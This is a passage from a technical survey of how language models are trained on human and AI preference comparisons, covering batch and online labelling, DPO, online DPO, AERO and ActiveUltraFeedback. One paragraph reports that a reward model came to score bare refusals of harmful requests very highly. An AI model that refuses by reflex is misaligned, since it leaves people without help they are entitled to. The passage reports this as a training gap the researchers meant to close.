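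Fresh labels also reinforced copying. The online models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers still preferred the Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm a summary's accuracy.

They had trouble catching this because the labels went straight into training. By the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The software was also hard to debug, since a bug in labelling, reward-model training or policy training would break the whole run. They recommended collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains.

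### Large batches and weekly rounds

Stiennon and colleagues followed this advice. They sent large batches of summaries to labellers and retrained the reward model on everything collected so far. The slower pace left time to train the labellers and answer their questions. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, beat human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from example summaries.

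The models were also larger than those of 2019, and the researchers ran no online version, so the experiment doesn't show that batches work better than online labels. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of the same kind would therefore add only about 3 points.

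Labels on an improved policy's responses may be more useful than labels on an earlier policy's. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, returned to regular updates at Anthropic, about once a week. In each round, they collected comparisons of their best policy's responses, mixed them with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They did this because training pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, where the reward model had few comparisons and was least reliable.

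They tested the idea with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only responses from early models. The other was an even mix of early responses, responses from the online policies, and responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix. The two runs used the same settings, so the gain came from the difference in the responses compared. Because the mix also included the reward model's picks, the test doesn't show how much the online policies contributed.

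New comparisons also became harder to predict. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of comparisons between early responses but only 67% of those between online responses. Training tends to make a policy's output less varied, which would narrow the next round of data. Bai and colleagues reduced this problem by showing crowdworkers responses from several stages of training at once.

When crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, they had to pick the more harmful of two responses. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data had few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests, so a bare refusal could score very well. Collecting more labels with the same question would have left this gap, and the researchers planned to ask crowdworkers to pick the best response instead.

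### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the policy on comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, uses the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged the equation to express the reward in terms of the policy:

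$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

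where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the ordinary reward-model loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of predicted rewards. A policy trained this way therefore contains an implicit reward model.

For example, the formula predicts a preference with 88% probability when the difference in brackets is 2. At $\beta = 0.1$, this requires the odds between the two responses to shift by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If the preferred response has 100 tokens, making each one 22% more likely is enough to produce that shift.

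On models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DPO's greatest effect was to make training on human preferences easier to try, because it needs less computation and simpler code.

DPO also breaks the loop, because its comparisons come from a fixed dataset and labellers see none of the model's new behaviour. Ideally the dataset contains the starting model's responses, but often they come from another model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists DPO's ability to use samples from any source as an advantage, but notes that no theory guarantees how much a lower loss will raise the expected reward.

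### Online versions of DPO

Guo and colleagues restored the loop in 2024 by collecting new pairs throughout DPO training. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes their method as follows:

1. Sample two responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask another language model which is better.
3. Update the policy with the DPO loss, or a similar one, and start again.

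The labeller is a language model because asking people at every update would cost too much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the policy generates several responses, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form the pair. This version therefore brings back the separate reward model that DPO removed, but training still needs no value function.

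Other versions work in rounds. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) used three rounds, each of which retrained the preference model on all the data so far and restarted the policy from its original weights. The resulting policy beat DPO and a related method trained on fixed data. Wolf and colleagues later found that retraining on all the data and restarting the policy also worked best in their four-round experiments.

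AI labellers may be better suited to scoring responses than to making the comparisons asked of people. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model agreed with people more often when it scored responses than when it chose between two. Christiano and colleagues had favoured comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent scores, but language models may not have the same difficulty.

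### Why fresh samples help

Comparisons provide little information about excellent responses that the policy rarely gives, just as they provide little about rare scoring events in games. Once training makes these responses more common, new comparisons provide more information about them.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Let $C$ measure how poorly the sampling policy covers the responses of the ideal policy. In the worst case, a method that samples only from the starting model needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$, while online DPO needs on the order of $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 requires $10{,}000\,C$ comparisons for the first method and $4.6\,C$ for online DPO.

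The advantage comes from repeated improvement. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy covers the good responses better, which makes the next batch more informative. The proof assumes a simple class of policies and a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. In the researchers' experiments with language models, online DPO also beat the fixed-data version. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses the training updates and finds, compatibly, that frequent high-quality responses strengthen them.

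Both arguments concern new labels on new responses. Many systems instead fit a reward model to human comparisons once, then use it to score new responses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that in theory this shouldn't help, because the policy's samples contain no new information about what people want, and the reward model can lose information from the original labels but can't add any. The researchers prove that online and offline training reach the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the policy and reward model can represent the same set of rewards.

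In practice, online training usually works better than offline training. Swamy and colleagues tested possible reasons on a summarisation task, using DPO to train both the online and the offline policies so that the algorithm couldn't explain the difference. The best-supported explanation was that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training then only has to search among policies that score well under such a rule. If this is right, the advantage should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

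### Consulting the costly labeller only when the ensemble disagrees

Online DPO needs a label for every new pair, even when the answer is easy to predict. *AERO* reduces the number with an ensemble of 20 small reward networks, or heads, that share one language model. Each round goes as follows:

1. Take 128 prompts and sample 20 responses to each from the current policy.
2. Record which response each head scores highest, as its vote.
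3. Calculate the entropy of the votes for each prompt, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of heads that chose response $j$.
4. Divide the prompts into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group at the threshold that separates them best.
5. Send one pair from each high-entropy prompt to the costly labeller. Label a pair from each low-entropy prompt with the ensemble's average prediction.
6. Train the heads on the costly labels only, and the policy on both kinds.

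A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0. A split of 17 to 3 gives 0.42, close to the median of 0.41 in one logged run. A split of 10, 5 and 5 gives 1.04, which about a tenth of prompts exceeded. The heads start with random weights, so every prompt goes to the labeller for the first eight rounds. These 1,024 labels serve the same purpose as the first batch of comparisons on Atari.

The program looks for a pair on which the heads' predictions differ when the costly labeller will label it, and picks the pair with the most confident predictions when the ensemble will. It also drops pairs for which the typical head predicts that either option is about equally likely to be preferred.

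*AERO* compares its method with online DPO and with SEA, an earlier method that mixes ensemble labels with costly ones but doesn't use disagreement to decide which prompts to send to the labeller. The table gives the number of costly labels and the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo's answers, corrected for the judge's preference for long responses.

| Policy | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
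| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9%, 64,000 labels | 14.2%, 45,300 labels | 15.3%, 31,500 labels |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8%, 64,000 labels | 11.5%, 45,300 labels | 11.7%, 27,300 labels |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5%, 38,400 labels | 44.4%, 27,300 labels | 44.4%, 18,300 labels |

AERO needed fewer than half as many labels as online DPO in all three cases. Its win rates were clearly higher than SEA's only on the Qwen model. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the 8B policies from online DPO and AERO scored too close to the untrained policy to distinguish them from it.

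Choosing prompts by disagreement seems to work. When the researchers sent the same share of prompts to the labeller but chose them at random, results were worse in all three runs. The automatic threshold looks less useful. A single run that sent only the 15% most disputed prompts to the labeller beat the starting policy 66.2% of the time with 10,400 labels. With the automatic threshold, the win rate was 63.8% to 64.6%, using about 27,000 labels.

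The ensemble's labels matched the costly labeller's on 76.4% of 6,381 pairs. Nearly a quarter were wrong, even though the program had chosen these pairs because the ensemble's predictions appeared certain. Keeping these labels out of the heads' training data prevents the ensemble from learning its own mistakes, but the policy still trains on them.

AERO also uses more computation, mainly because it generates 20 responses per prompt. Over three runs on the smallest Llama model, it took about 160 GPU-hours and 81,800 labels, compared with 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 labels for online DPO. Each extra GPU-hour saved roughly 1,200 labels. That saving would be well worth the computation with human labellers, but the labels in these experiments came from a reward model that always gives the same output for the same input.

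### When a fixed dataset does as well

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online training is limited to what the policy actually produces, so it mostly reshapes existing behaviour. A fixed dataset can include responses the policy would hardly ever write. Kim and colleagues also show in theory that carefully chosen comparisons from outside the policy can remove the dependence on coverage, so two rounds are enough.

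*ActiveUltraFeedback* builds such a dataset. For each batch of 64 prompts, 30 open models with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters write responses. An ensemble of small reward heads, attached to a frozen reward model, predicts a range for the quality of each response. A selection rule uses these predictions to pick two responses per prompt, and a large language model judges them. The heads then train on all the comparisons so far, which affects which responses are compared in the next batch. The policy is outside this loop and trains on the dataset only once it is finished.

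Suppose the heads predict a reward between 2.5 and 3.5 for response A, between 1 and 4 for B, and between −1.5 and −0.5 for C.

- InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range of possible preference probabilities. A could beat B with a probability anywhere from 18% to 92%, so it picks A and B.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest possible preference probability. B could beat C with a probability of 99.6%, so it picks B and C.
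- DRTS draws a random reward for each response from its range and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest. It picks A and C two-thirds of the time, and B and C otherwise.

The table shows how much each rule improved a policy's average score on four benchmarks and a reward model's score on a fifth. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. Double Thompson sampling looks for two responses that could each be the best.

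| How the pairs were chosen | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large Qwen 3 model against a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Choosing uncertain pairs helped the policy less than choosing pairs at random. The policy learned most from pairs in which one response was much better than the other. With double Thompson sampling, the preferred and rejected responses averaged 4.9 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.8 and 2.0 with DRTS. DeltaUCB works much like UBP2's rule for choosing pairs, which also did better than disagreement sampling.

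Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the benchmark score from a full dataset chosen without the ensemble. Variety among the 30 models mattered more than their number. Using only the 15 largest hurt performance substantially, while the five largest and five smallest together remained competitive with all 30.

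The method in the last row of the table needed no labels. It pairs responses from Qwen 3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters and always counts the larger model's response as better. It gave the best result with DPO, mostly because of one benchmark, but did much worse with two other training algorithms and produced a poor reward model. For DPO on everyday prompts, a fixed rule can evidently replace both the labeller and the loop.

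The method needs fewer labels, but generating 30 responses to every prompt takes a lot of compute. All the judgements came from a language model, which picked the same winner as an existing preference dataset in 76.7% of cases. People might disagree with it in ways that these benchmarks don't measure.

### How the loop runs now

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, published in 2026, describes standard practice as treating the comparisons as a fixed dataset, whether they are used to train a reward model or for DPO. AI has also replaced human labelling in the recipes for several open models. Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 were trained on datasets in which a language model had scored the responses. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, both released in 2025, used pairs of responses from a larger and a smaller model in the same family, with no judge to compare them.

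Reinforcement learning on the policy's own fresh output has remained more common than collecting fresh comparisons. Swamy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers almost always trained the most capable models by fitting a reward model and then using it for online reinforcement learning. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also learned from their own new responses. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so developers can train on rollouts without a labeller or a learned reward.

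Some commercial chat services still collect new human comparisons by showing users two responses and asking which is better. Like the contractors in 2017, these users judge the current model's behaviour, but they choose their own prompts and receive no instructions on what counts as better. *AERO* says its experiments do not cover this setting.
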